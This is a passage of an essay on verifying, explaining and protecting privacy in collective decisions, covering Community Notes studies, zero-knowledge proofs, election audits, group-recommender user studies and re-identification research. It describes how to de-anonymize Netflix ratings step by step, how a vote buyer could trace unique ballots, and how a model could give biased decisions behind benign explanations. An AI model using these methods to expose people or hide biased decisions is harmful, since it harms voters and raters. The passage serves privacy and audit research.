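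A check is valid only for the date of the data it uses. If someone reruns the calculation a week later and gets a different status, that doesn't show that X made an error. The rerun also doesn't show which status was better, since the early raters may have been unrepresentative or the later ones partisan.

In data up to December 2025, Nudo and colleagues found that 20% of the roughly 1.3 million raters had given about 80% of the ratings. When they reran the algorithm without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) lost their status. When they removed the 10,000 most active, about 0.8% of raters, the set of notes with "not helpful" status overlapped with the original set by only 69%.

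These figures probably overstate how easily statuses change in practice, because X normally stops updating a note's status after 14 days and Nudo and colleagues switched this off. Removing very active people also removes many ratings, so we would need to compare the results with removing the same number at random to know how much depends on who gave them. Still, the experiment tests how much the output depends on a few participants, which a plain replication does not, and anyone with the released files can run the same test.

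No one can measure the algorithm's errors from the real ratings alone, because the true helpfulness of each note is unknown. Truong and colleagues therefore simulated notes whose helpfulness they had set, generated ratings for them, and ran X's code. When all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish 1.3% of the helpful notes. With ratings as sparse as the real ones, it generally missed more than 40% of them, although the paper's discussion gives 30 to 40% for the most favourable conditions. It missed more than 80% when raters differed greatly in how generous they were. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of the published ones were unhelpful.

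The code ran as intended in all these simulations, so an exact replication would have reproduced every mistake. A spot check could also be misleading. In most conditions, fewer than 20% of the unpublished notes were helpful, so an auditor who sampled them might conclude that the system worked well, even though the algorithm had failed to publish a large share of all the helpful notes.

Truong and colleagues also simulated contributors who deliberately gave helpful notes bad ratings. These contributors could keep almost all the helpful notes on one side from appearing if they made up 5 to 20% of raters, depending on how polarised the others were. Under the conditions most favourable to the algorithm, this took about 20%, and notes on the other side were unaffected. The simulations show that the rule can fail badly even when X applies it correctly. They don't show how often this happens, because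 they rely on assumptions about how people rate, and nobody knows how many real contributors behave this way.

Contributors also have a reason to predict the outcome instead of giving their own opinion. Since September 2022, they have earned the right to write notes by giving ratings that agree with the notes' eventual statuses. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared the months before and after this change and found that the share of raters on the minority side of the main divide fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and their factors moved closer to zero. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and the model's measure of shared viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

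The pattern is consistent with people adjusting their ratings to the result they expect, but Twitter also got a new owner in October 2022 and opened the programme to a wider public soon afterwards. Following the same 1,202 people excludes newcomers from the comparison, but those events may still have changed how these people rated. If contributors do rate strategically, a replication confirms that their predictions of the result were combined correctly. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to contributors whose ratings are consistent once the model has accounted for their viewpoint, so that people who regularly disagree with the majority could keep their influence.

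### Proving a computation without revealing the data

Outsiders can rerun X's algorithm because X publishes the code and the ratings. Operators that have to keep a model or the participants' inputs secret can instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a computation was correct without revealing the secret data.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies this to explanations. In its example, a bank uses a secret model to reject a loan application and has an incentive to give an explanation that the applicant can't contest. Since nobody else can see the model, the bank could also generate the explanation with a different model from the one that made the decision. ExpProof prevents this in three steps.

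1. Before it receives any applications, the bank publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the model's internal numbers without revealing them. If the bank later uses a different model, the proof will fail.
2. For each application, the bank computes a decision and an explanation. The explanation comes from a method called LIME, which makes many slightly altered copies of the application and runs the model on them. LIME then fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the model's behaviour near this application, and reports the features with the largest weights. The bank and the applicant both contribute to the random numbers behind the copies, so the bank can't choose convenient ones.
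3. The bank sends the applicant a proof that the committed model and LIME produced this explanation. The applicant's software checks the proof without access to the model.

In tests with small neural networks, generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. The proof was at most 13 kilobytes. Yadav and colleagues also tested a variant that first looks for a nearby application on which the model decides differently, then explains the decision around that point. Generating a proof for this variant took 4.85 minutes, and checking it took 0.30 seconds. The networks had only two layers of 16 units each, so these times can't be used to estimate how long the process would take for a large language model.

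The proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly, but not that LIME's weighted sum faithfully describes the model. Yadav and colleagues also warn that a bank could train a model to make biased decisions while producing harmless-looking explanations. The proof would still be valid. An outsider could detect this only if the bank also proved how it trained the model.

In many aggregation systems, the rule is public and the inputs are secret, so the operator would commit to the inputs instead of a model. For the restaurants, it could commit to the 15 ratings and prove that each one is between 1 and 5 and that restaurant X has the highest total. Without the limits on each rating, the operator could enter a 50 for its favourite. Each member could check that the commitment contains their own ratings, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the ratings. But the proof would not show that the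 five members are real people.

### Verifiable elections and audits

Voters should be able to verify an election's result while their ballots remain secret. End-to-end verifiable voting lets voters confirm that officials recorded their ballots correctly and lets anyone confirm the count.

1. The voting machine encrypts the voter's choice and prints a receipt with a code. The code identifies the encrypted ballot but does not reveal the vote, so the voter can't use it to sell their vote.
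2. Before casting the ballot, the voter can challenge the machine to show how it encrypted the choice. If the machine changed the vote, the voter will find out. A challenged ballot doesn't count, because its content is no longer secret, and the voter fills in a new one.
3. Officials publish all the encrypted ballots. Voters use their codes to check that theirs are on the list.
4. Officials combine the encrypted ballots into an encrypted total, and decrypt only the total. They publish zero-knowledge proofs that every ballot contains a valid vote and that the decryption is correct.

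A few challenges can protect many voters. If the machines alter 1% of votes and can't predict which voters will challenge them, the probability that 500 random challenges all miss the fraud is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. But some voters have to make challenges and look up their codes. Observers also have to compare the number of ballots with the number of people who voted, since officials could otherwise add ballots for people who stayed home.

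A risk-limiting audit checks the result against paper ballots, so it does not depend on the software that counted them. The risk limit is the largest probability that the audit confirms a wrong winner. If the limit is 5% and the announced winner lost, the audit leads to a full hand count at least 95% of the time.

Suppose a million people vote, and officials announce that A beat B by 60% to 40%. In BRAVO, a common audit method, auditors draw paper ballots at random and keep a running score that starts at 1. They multiply the score by 1.2 for each ballot for A and by 0.8 for each ballot for B, which are the candidates' announced shares divided by one half. With a risk limit of 5%, they can stop when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 0.05. If the first 150 ballots include 90 for A and 60 for B, the score is 1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰, or about 20.5, and the audit confirms that A won.

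To see why this works, suppose the election was really a tie. Each ballot is then equally likely to multiply the score by 1.2 or by 0.8. These average to 1, so the expected score stays at 1, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If B actually won, the probability is lower still. If the score does not reach 20, the auditors keep drawing ballots until they have counted them all by hand.

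The size of the sample depends mainly on the margin. If A won by 60% to 40%, the audit needs about 150 ballots on average. If A won by 51% to 49%, it needs about 15,000. In both cases, officials must be able to show that the paper ballots are the ones voters marked, with none added, removed or replaced.

Community Notes has no equivalent of the paper ballot, because the only record of the ratings available to outsiders is the one X publishes. In a consultation, people's written responses can serve that purpose. Suppose a language model reports that 60% of 50,000 responses oppose a proposal and 40% support it. Auditors could draw responses at random, read each one and update the score in the same way. On average, they would need to read about 150 to confirm that opponents outnumber supporters, though this would not confirm that the figure is exactly 60%. The risk limit would hold only if the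 auditors read the responses correctly, and two auditors might disagree about how to classify an ambiguous response.

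## What explanations do for the people who read them

An audit needs only a few people who know what to check. Most voters, group members and consultation respondents will at best read an explanation and then judge the result. The explanation might help them understand how the system works or notice that the result is wrong, or it might make the result seem fairer or more satisfying.

Any of these effects can occur without the others. Suppose the approval rule has picked restaurant Z from the ratings table, and member 5, who gave Z a 1, reads that Z has the most ratings above 3. Member 5 may understand this and confirm it by counting the ratings, but still think the choice unfair and be dissatisfied with it. Member 1, who gave Z a 4, may be satisfied without reading the explanation. A study that measures only satisfaction therefore can't show that an explanation has informed anyone.

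### Testing whether people understand the rule

Waterschoot and Tintarev tested understanding directly. Each of their 271 participants saw recommendations from one of three rules (additive, least misery or approval). A third got no explanation, a third got one sentence, and a third got the sentence with a bar chart of the ratings. This made nine groups of about 30 people.

Everyone began with six practice cases. In each one, they saw how five friends had rated ten restaurants and which restaurants the group had already visited. They chose a restaurant for the group, saw the system's recommendation and any explanation, and chose again. After the practice cases, they answered six test questions, two of each of three types. We can illustrate the types with our own ratings table and least misery, which picks Y.

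- **Prediction:** which restaurant will the system pick? If Y has closed, the answer is X, because its lowest rating is 2 and Z's is 1.
- **Counterfactual:** which change would alter the pick? If member 5 raises their rating of Z from 1 to 4, Z's lowest rating becomes 4 and Z replaces Y.
- **Error detection:** the system has picked X, so is that correct? It is not, because Y has a lowest rating of 3 and X has a 2.

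| Correct answers | No explanation | Text | Text and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 73% | 81% | 74% |
| Counterfactual | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Error detection | 82% | 91% | 84% |
| Average | 69% | 75% | 70% |

The explanations had no statistically significant effect on scores or on how well participants thought they understood the system. A modest benefit is still possible. People who read the text averaged 6 points more than people with no explanation, but individual scores varied so much that the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 14. The 9-point gap in error detection is the largest of the six differences from the group without explanations, so it could well be due to chance.

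Error detection looks like the easiest task because its questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%, while the other questions had at least four options. After allowing for guessing, people without an explanation did about equally well at prediction and error detection. Counterfactual questions were much harder. They took nearly two minutes each, compared with less than one for a prediction, probably because participants had to apply the rule again for every possible change.

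The rule itself made a difference. Compared with participants who saw approval, those who saw least misery scored higher on the test questions, and those who saw the additive rule felt they understood it better. Waterschoot and Tintarev describe these comparisons between rules as exploratory, so another study should confirm them before anyone relies on them. Least misery did well even though its explanation was the misleading sentence about nobody having "a real problem" with the restaurant, so participants probably learned the rule from the practice cases.

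Approval may have done worse because its threshold is hard to work out from examples. But the text explanation stated the threshold, and the study found no sign that explanations helped more with approval than with the other rules.

Participants rated their own understanding lower after the test questions than before, which suggests that some had overestimated it. Waterschoot and Tintarev also cite a survey of user studies of AI explanations in general. It found that explanations made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on how well they understood it when tested. An operator who only asks users whether an explanation was clear could easily get a misleading answer.

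### What the ratings already told them

Participants without an explanation could still see every rating, and they had seen six recommendations from the same rule. Waterschoot and Tintarev think that people stop trying to understand a system once they know it well enough for their purposes, and that the ratings and earlier recommendations were enough for most participants.

The experiment therefore shows that a sentence or a chart adds little for people who already have all this information. It is weaker evidence about people who get a single result and can't see what anyone else said, as is normal for those who answer a public consultation. The participants were also choosing among unnamed restaurants for imaginary friends. Waterschoot and Tintarev suggest that people may need explanations more when they have more at stake, as when choosing a holiday.

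### Judging the explanation or the restaurant

Other research seems more encouraging. In *Social Choice-based Explanations*, Tran, Atas and colleagues (2020) report that explanations that consider the preferences of all or most group members did best on perceived fairness, perceived consensus and satisfaction. Their 135 participants, staff and students at universities in Austria and Vietnam, played a consultant to a group of four friends. Each participant rated six explanations, one for each of six rules, by saying, for example, how far they agreed that the explanation "convinces you that the group recommendation is fair to group members".

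The four friends had rated three restaurants as follows.

| | Alex | Anna | Sam | Leo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Restaurant B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Restaurant C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The additive rule picks B, which has 13 points against 12 for A and 8 for C. Another rule, called most pleasure, picks the restaurant with the highest single rating. This is C, which got that rating from Alex and a 1 from everyone else.

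Tran and colleagues ranked all the fairness ratings for the one-sentence explanations and averaged the ranks for each rule, with higher numbers meaning fairer. The additive explanation averaged 144, approval 136, majority ("most group members like it") 132, least misery 115 and most pleasure 57. The differences among the top four were too small to be statistically reliable. The study's firm result is that people found the most pleasure explanation, which cited one person's enthusiasm, less fair than the others.

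Even that result may reflect the choice of restaurant rather than the explanation. No participant saw a recommendation without an explanation, and probably no explanation could have made restaurant C seem fair to Anna, Sam and Leo.

Waterschoot and Tintarev cite an earlier experiment that found no effect of explanations on perceived fairness, consensus or satisfaction. It showed 399 people the same four friends and restaurants, with either no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a more detailed one. Each person saw only one rule and rated the recommendation, not the explanation. The "most pleasure" rule again came last on all three measures, with or without an explanation. A second experiment with more complicated groups also found no benefit from explanations.

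The two sets of results are compatible. People who compare six explanations can find some more convincing than others, even if none would have changed their opinion of the restaurant. For an operator who wants people to see a decision as fair, the experiment with a no-explanation group is the better guide, and its results suggest improving the decision rather than the explanation.

For groups that meet regularly, Tran and colleagues also tried adding a sentence saying that the decision supports members who did badly in previous ones. The sentence made the most-pleasure explanation seem fairer, but it lowered the additive explanation's score for consensus. The other eight comparisons showed no significant change. A promise to give members who lost out priority next time made no significant difference to perceived fairness or consensus for any rule.

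The extra sentence about past decisions can also be unfaithful. The additive rule ignores past decisions, so if it favours someone who lost last month, that is a coincidence. An operator should mention the past only if the system takes it into account.

### When people's last choice wins

Explanations may matter more to people whose preferred option lost. Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022), in *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction*, tested this in 29-voter elections among three brands of cereal. Each of the 465 participants in the main experiments played one voter and was assigned a ranking of the brands. To make participants care about the result, the researchers paid them a bonus that depended on the winner's place in that ranking. The winner was never the participant's first choice, and no participant learned which voting rule had picked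 it.

Some participants saw a list of reasons for the result. The researchers got these reasons by asking other people to suggest some and vote for the most convincing, and by writing a program to generate them from the ballots. The program compares the candidates on six features, including first-place votes, Borda points, head-to-head contests and last-place votes. It discards any feature on which a rival does better than the winner, then sorts the rest by the size of the winner's lead.

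Both kinds of explanation raised satisfaction and acceptance when the winner was the participant's last choice. The program's explanations worked about as well as the human contributors' and cost much less. They also left fewer readers thinking that another candidate should have won.

This last result needs care because the program can generate arguments for more than one winner from the same ballots. The experiment included two pairs of elections in which the ballots were identical but the winners differed. In each pair, one winner led only on first-place votes, and the other led on the remaining five features. For example, this pattern occurs with one ballot for *abc*, four for *acb*, seven for *bac*, six for *bca*, seven for *cab* and four for *cba*. Candidate *b* has 13 first places and *c* has 11, but *c* has 32 Borda points to 31 for *b*, wins both head-to-head contests and has the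 fewest last places.

If *b* wins, the program mentions only the first places, and if *c* wins, it can mention everything else. Either way, the reader sees true statements and no sign that there is a case for anyone else. The experiment shows that such statements help people accept a disappointing result, but not that they help people judge whether they should accept it.

Publishing all six features, including those on which the winner trails, would be fairer to the reader. But it might persuade fewer people, so an operator who measures success by acceptance would have a reason not to do it. This seems to me the main danger of treating satisfaction as the purpose of an explanation.

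### Feeling heard

A public consultation can also affect whether people think anyone is listening. In *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026) built VoicesView, a tool for two American cities, Ann Arbor and Seattle. A user picks a topic such as housing, and the tool finds ten comments residents have made about it at council meetings. A language model summarises the comments, with a citation for every claim. Clicking a citation opens the full comment and the video of the person making it.

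The study's 72 participants answered a survey, used the tool for a median of about seven minutes, and received a second survey two days later.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that their voice is heard in local government decisions | 28% | 46% |
| Agree that speakers at meetings are good advocates for issues they care about | 49% | 62% |
| Agree that these speakers can influence the council | 49% | 51% |
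| Know their city's rule on public comments | 53% | 74% |

Yan and colleagues describe no control group, so it is unclear how much of this the tool caused. People may answer differently the second time they see a question, or give answers they think the researchers want. Knowledge may have improved simply because some participants remembered the correct rule, which the first survey showed to everyone as soon as they had answered the question.

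The participants were also unusual. They had volunteered for a study of local politics, 72% had a degree, and only 4% were Republicans. For the four topics that the tool suggested, the researchers picked the ten comments by hand and tried to balance opposing views, so a fully automatic version might leave a different impression.

Yan and colleagues expected no change in beliefs about influence, because VoicesView contains nothing about how the council voted. It also contains nothing to show that the council listened, so if the tool did make people feel more heard, they may not have had good reason to. Yan and colleagues point to research on procedural justice, which finds that a chance to speak makes a process seem fairer even when it doesn't affect the decision, and suggest that seeing others raise the same concerns may work similarly. A council could therefore get credit for listening without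 changing how it decides.

Fourteen participants asked for information about council decisions and what happened afterwards, and one wrote, "I want to know if public opinion shaped decisions." A summary of comments can't show whether it did, however good its citations are. The council would have to publish which comments it considered and what it did about them.

### Whether readers open the sources

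Citations help readers catch errors only if readers open them. VoicesView recorded clicks on citations, but Yan and colleagues don't give a total in their account of how people used it. Comments in Ann Arbor average 330 words, so reading ten would take about 14 minutes at 240 words a minute. The typical participant spent half that time on the whole tool. That figure may miss some reading, because it counts any pause longer than two minutes as two minutes, but most people probably checked a few comments at most.

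Fifteen participants said they wanted accurate or well-sourced information from such a tool. People can value citations without opening them, and even an unopened citation may make a summary look reliable. That would be a problem if the model had attached the citation to a claim it got from somewhere else.

Participants in the restaurant study learned from the error-detection questions that the recommendation might be wrong. A group about to book a table gets no such warning, so the answers to those questions don't settle how people behave in practice. Waterschoot and Tintarev cite research in which machine-learning practitioners worked faster but less accurately when they had tools for interpreting a model. Explanations may therefore make some people less careful. Researchers could test this directly for consultations by putting deliberate errors into some summaries and comparing how many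 readers notice them with and without citations.

How much an explanation helps its readers probably depends largely on how much work it takes to check. Readers can count the approvals in the ratings table in seconds. One cited response can't confirm that many people worried about cost, but if the explanation gave a count and linked to ten randomly chosen responses from those counted, readers could read them in a few minutes and might find a mistake.

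### Explanations in layers

One way to serve different readers is to start with a short explanation and let people ask for more. For restaurant Z, the layers could be:

1. "Z has the most ratings above 3. It has four, and X has three."
2. "A rating of exactly 3 does not count. If it did, Y would have won with five, against four each for X and Z."
3. The full ratings, if the group has agreed to share them, and the code that counts them.

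The first layer is enough for most members of the group. A decision-maker can use the second to see how fragile the result is, and the third is for an auditor. VoicesView has a similar structure, with a summary, then comments, then video.

The research that Waterschoot and Tintarev review gives some support for layered explanations. In a system that recommends scientific papers, users valued choosing how much explanation they got, and they rated the most advanced explanations highest for transparency and trust. These are opinions, though, and the restaurant study found that extra detail did not improve test scores. Another experiment found that explaining a system as a whole helped people spot wrong recommendations efficiently, while also explaining individual recommendations was more helpful for working out how to improve them. The best argument for layers is that readers have different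 tasks, not that everyone will understand more.

The second layer is also useful because participants in the restaurant study got almost half of the counterfactual questions wrong, with or without an explanation. Software can compute the answers instantly, so an operator who wants people to know what would have changed the result should tell them.

The risk is that an operator puts an awkward fact where few people will see it. If the choice between Y and Z depends on whether a 3 counts as approval, that fact arguably belongs in the first layer, even though it makes the explanation longer.

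### Choosing a simpler rule

Based on their results, Waterschoot and Tintarev instead advise designers to choose a more straightforward rule if understanding is a priority. They suggest that least misery or the additive rule may be better than approval.

This is sensible when several rules would suit the group equally well. But changing the rule can change the result, as in our table, where each of the three rules picks a different restaurant. A group that wants to please as many members as possible has a reason to use approval, and switching to a rule that is somewhat easier to follow would mean giving up the outcome it prefers. Switching can do more harm in public decisions. Majority vote is much easier to explain than the Community Notes algorithm, but it would let the larger camp decide which notes appear.

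It is also not obvious which rules are simple. The Borda rule only requires adding up points, but justifying its result from axioms can take many steps. People did well on the test questions with least misery, but they rated their own understanding highly with the additive rule.

Practice may be a better alternative where the more complicated rule has advantages. In the restaurant study, people who had no explanation still got 69% of the questions right after six examples. A city that wants to use the Method of Equal Shares could let residents try it on a small imaginary budget before they vote, so they can see which projects win when they change their ballots.

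## What explanations reveal about participants

An explanation detailed enough to check can also reveal how individual participants voted or what they wrote. How much this matters depends on who reads it. Member 5 may not care if a stranger learns that somebody gave restaurant Z a 1, but may care a lot if the other four members learn who it was. A voter may be happy to tell a few colleagues about a ballot but not want it in a public file that an employer can search. Readers can also work out things the operator never stated by combining the explanation with what they already know.

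### Subtracting everyone else

Suppose the operator explains the additive rule's choice by publishing the totals, which are 20 for X, 17 for Z and 15 for Y. Members 1 to 4 can add up their own ratings of X, which total 18, and subtract this from 20 to learn that member 5 gave X a 2. The same method gives 1 for Z and 3 for Y, so they learn all of member 5's ratings.

From the totals, the other members can work out which of 25 possible pairs of ratings Member 5 gave X and Z. If they had heard only that X won outright, they could have ruled out just the six pairs that would have put Z level or ahead, leaving 19.

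In a group of five, four people would have to combine their ratings to work out the fifth person's from the totals. In a group of three, two people can do it, and in a couple, each person can work out the other's ratings alone.

Figures that seem harmless separately can reveal more together. The ratings table ends with three summary rows: the total, the lowest rating and the number of ratings above 3. An operator might publish only those rows, to show how much the result depends on the rule. But for each restaurant, only one set of ratings fits all three figures. Z has four ratings above 3, which must add up to at least 16, and a lowest rating of 1. Since the total is 17, the ratings are four 4s and a 1. Y has a lowest rating of 3 and a total of 15, so everyone gave it a 3. For X, only 5, 5, 5, 3 and 2 fit. The rows don't show who gave which rating of X or Z, but member 5, who gave Z the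 1, can work out that everyone else gave it a 4.

### Explanations that single someone out

Explanations based on influence can directly expose a person's opinions. Under the approval rule, member 4 was the only member whose absence would have kept Z from beating X. Anyone who reads that "member 4 decided it" can infer that member 4 rated Z above 3 and X at 3 or below.

Leaving out the name only partly protects the decisive member's privacy. Members 1 to 3 each approve of both restaurants, so each knows their own vote was not decisive. If they tell each other this, they can narrow the decisive member down to 4 or 5, and people who have eaten together before can probably guess which.

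A more accurate explanation can reveal more about participants. The stock sentence for least misery, "no group member has a real problem with it", is sometimes false, but it protects the person who gave the low rating. The more accurate version, which gives each restaurant's lowest rating, shows the group that somebody dislikes the place they are about to visit. An operator could avoid this by stating the rule without the ratings, but then the group couldn't check the result.

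### What people mind their group knowing

Najafian, Delic and colleagues (2021), in *Factors Influencing Privacy Concern for Explanations of Group Recommendation*, studied privacy concerns in 38 real groups of three. Half the groups were friends. The other half were people who were not close and had unequal positions, such as staff and their manager.

All 114 participants imagined planning an outing in Amsterdam and read the same explanation, with their own names and ages filled in. An app had recommended a cannabis café because one group member, called Carol in the template, would love it. The explanation also said that Carol was feeling sad and would be hard to talk out of the visit, that she was in a nearby park, and that the other two members were at an LGBTQ+ bar. Participants then rated several statements, including one that the explanation showed more about them than they were comfortable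 with.

People in Carol's position, whose tastes differed from those of the rest of the group, were more concerned than the others. So were people in the groups with unequal positions. In written comments, 16 of the 57 people in those groups objected to the disclosure of sexual orientation, compared with 3 of the 57 in groups of friends. Agreeable and extraverted people also reported more concern.

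The result for minority tastes is hard to interpret because the explanation revealed different things about different members. Carol was the only member whose mood it mentioned, so it is not surprising that 13 of the 38 people in her position objected to the disclosure of emotions, compared with 8 of the other 76. But 12 of the 38 also objected to the disclosure of sexual orientation, again compared with 8 of the 76, even though the explanation had placed the other two members in the bar. The difference in content therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Carol also got the group outing she wanted, so someone like member 5, who is exposed and outvoted, might feel worse.

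Concern about privacy doesn't always change what people do. In *Exploring User Concerns about Disclosing Location and Emotion Information in Group Recommendations*, Najafian, Draws and colleagues (2021) asked each participant to name two real acquaintances of unequal status, such as a lecturer and a fellow student, and imagine a group chat with them. A chatbot offered arguments for visiting or skipping a place, based on an invented location and mood. Participants could share the exact location, only the neighbourhood, or neither. They could also say that they felt grief, say only that they felt sad, or leave their mood out.

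| | Full detail | Partial detail | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| Emotion | 27% | 40% | 33% |

These figures come from the first 362 participants, who had to convince the group. Neither personality nor having a minority preference had a statistically significant effect on what they shared. The researchers suspected that the pressure to persuade had hidden such differences, so they recruited another 179 people, whose imagined companions agreed at once. This second group disclosed less about their emotions, but the two groups did not differ significantly in what they disclosed about location. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers ran the two versions one after the other instead of assigning people to them at random.

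Participants could add information but not withdraw it, as in a real chat. About 16% went back and disclosed more, and most of these had a minority preference. One wrote that "the group members were argumentative and kept pushing".

A third experiment with the same chatbot let 278 participants choose whether to share seven kinds of personal information, including budget, health and religion. Half had a competitive task, in which they had to persuade the group, and half had a cooperative one, in which they only had to help it reach a decision. People who saw more risk in disclosure shared less in the competitive task, but perceived risk was not a significant predictor in the cooperative one. The difference between the two tasks was only just significant (p = 0.043). The researchers suggest that designers who need people to share information should emphasise cooperation. That might well increase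 disclosure, but it would do so because people had stopped weighing the risk, which would be no lower than before.

Both chatbot experiments used invented information and imaginary conversations, so they may understate how careful people are with real secrets. They still suggest that an operator should ask people before a disagreement starts what it may reveal, because someone already losing the argument is in a poor position to refuse.

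### Ballots in a public proof

A justification from axioms can disclose more than the totals do, because many such justifications include every ballot. The proof for the eight-voter election, in which the Borda rule elects *a*, has to list all eight ballots to show that their pairwise margins match those of the artificial ones. The list has no names, but all eight ballots are different, and only one ranks *d* first. A colleague who knows that *d* is a particular voter's favourite can therefore find the rest of that voter's ranking.

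In a large election with few candidates, many people submit the same ballot, so individuals are harder to find. This protection disappears with more candidates, because ten candidates can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. A vote buyer could tell each seller to rank a particular candidate first and the other nine in a prescribed order, then look for that ballot in the published file. Nine candidates can be ordered in 362,880 ways, enough to give every seller a different ballot.

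Publishing the margins instead of the ballots prevents outsiders from looking up one person's ranking and still lets them confirm that *a* is the Borda winner. However, if seven of the eight voters share their ballots, they can subtract their own preferences from the margins and recover the eighth ballot. They can even do this with just the four Borda scores, because subtracting their own points leaves 3 for the eighth voter's favourite, 2 for the second choice, and so on.

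### Finding people in data without names

Looking up a colleague's ballot is a small example of re-identification, or linking a nameless record to a person. The best-known case involving ratings began in October 2006, when Netflix offered a million dollars for a better recommendation algorithm and published about 100 million film ratings by 480,000 subscribers for contestants to use. Netflix had removed the names and said that subscribers probably couldn't reliably find even their own records.

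Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this was wrong. Their method works as follows.

1. The attacker starts with a few films that the target has rated, along with approximate ratings and dates. Some of these may be mistaken.
2. A program compares this information with every record in the data. It gives a record more points the closer its ratings and dates are to the known ones. Rarely rated films count for more, because the program divides the points by the logarithm of the number of people who rated the film. A match on a film with 100 raters is therefore worth 2.5 times as much as a match on one with 100,000.
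3. The program accepts the record with the highest score only if it is ahead of the runner-up by more than 1.5 standard deviations of the scores. Otherwise it concludes that the target is not in the data.

The program could uniquely identify 99% of records from eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates accurate to within two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough to identify 68%. Without any dates, it could still identify 84% if the attacker correctly knew six out of eight films outside the 500 most rated, which the attacker could learn by chatting with a colleague about films.

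Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried the method on a few dozen people who had rated films publicly on IMDb. It found two of them in the Netflix data, with scores 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next-best record. They had no way to confirm the matches with Netflix, but gaps that large are very unlikely to be coincidences. One person's private ratings included strong opinions about political documentaries and religious films, which his public ratings did not reveal. The sample was too small to show how many IMDb users someone could find this way.

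### What this means for Community Notes

X publishes the ratings that contributors give to notes, so outsiders can rerun its algorithm. The data must link all of a contributor's ratings because the algorithm uses them to estimate that person's viewpoint. These links also allowed researchers to follow 1,202 people from one period to the next. Each contributor's record is therefore a long list of judgements without a name, like a Netflix subscriber's.

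The list is also likely to be distinctive. On the figures given earlier, about 1.3 million contributors have rated 1.8 million notes, averaging more than 100 ratings each. The least active 80% of contributors average about 30 each, and few of them can have rated the same 30 notes.

An attacker has no counterpart to IMDb, because contributors don't usually post their ratings under their own names. But some ratings become known. Suppose a Telegram channel asks its subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful, and one replies that they have done so. Anyone who reads the reply knows one of that person's ratings and roughly when they gave it. If 200 people rated the note "not helpful", the subscriber is one of them. A similar reply from the same person about another note might leave only one candidate.

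A successful match would expose every other rating that person has given. It would probably also expose their political leanings, since Nudo and colleagues could estimate contributors' leanings from ratings alone. Narayanan and Shmatikov point out that once someone has linked a record to a real name, any later activity they can connect with the record loses its anonymity too.

This is an argument by analogy, and only trying to identify contributors in the real data could show how many are identifiable. The risk seems worth taking seriously, because people who judge political claims may face harassment for it. But outsiders used these data to discover most of what the public knows about the algorithm's errors and the influence of very active raters. If X withheld the ratings, contributors would be safer, but everyone would have to trust X's account of how it picks the notes.

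### Inferring who took part

Sometimes the fact that a person took part is itself sensitive. Everyone in the restaurant group knows who the members are, but someone who responds to a consultation for victims of domestic violence may not want others to know. Membership inference means working out from a system's outputs whether a given person's data were used.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, showed that explanations of a machine-learning model's predictions can let an attacker infer whether a record was in the training data. They trained classifiers on six datasets and explained each prediction with a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how strongly a small change in each input would affect the output. Training usually makes a model's predictions confident for the records it was trained on, so small changes to those records have little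 effect on the output and the numbers in the gradient vary little. The researchers therefore guessed that a record was in the training data if the variance of its gradient was below a threshold.

Half of the records tested had been in the training data, so randomly guessing whether a record had been would be right 50% of the time. The attack did better than chance on shopping records with 600 features and hospital records with 6,170. It was ineffective on images and on two datasets with far fewer features, where the models were about as accurate on new records as on training records. Explanations that average the gradient over many noisy copies of the input also gave the attacker no advantage.

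An attack that is right slightly more than half the time may not identify anyone with confidence. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju, 2024) therefore measures how many members of the training data an attacker can find while misidentifying only 0.1% of non-members as members. The attacker trains many models with and without the target's record, notes how large the numbers in the explanations are in each case, and checks which case better fits the real model's explanation.

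On one standard set of images, this attack found about 9.3% of members at that error rate, while the older variance attack found about 0.1%. If an attacker tested 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the older attack would flag about one of each, which is no better than guessing. The new one would flag about 93 members and one non-member, so almost all of its flags would be correct. Its success ranged from about 1% of members on a set of traffic signs to about 21% on a set of food photographs.

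*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih et al., 2026) tests 15 explanation methods on image classifiers with a stronger attack, and reports that default settings can leak up to 74.9% more membership information than earlier work had found. Adding noise to the explanations, limiting extreme values and hiding parts of them reduced the leakage by 46.5 to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. These reductions are relative and were measured against a particular attack. Each new attack has outdone the previous one, so the reductions don't guarantee an operator the same protection against later attacks.

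### From classifiers to votes and summaries

The results on classifiers apply only to some aggregation systems. A group recommender that learns to predict ratings from thousands of users' histories is also a trained model, and an explanation of its predictions could leak information about those users. The attacks worked best on models that fitted their training data much more closely than new data, so the risk depends on how the operator trained the model. A plain voting rule has no training data to leak, and a language model that wasn't trained on the responses it summarises can't leak them as training data.

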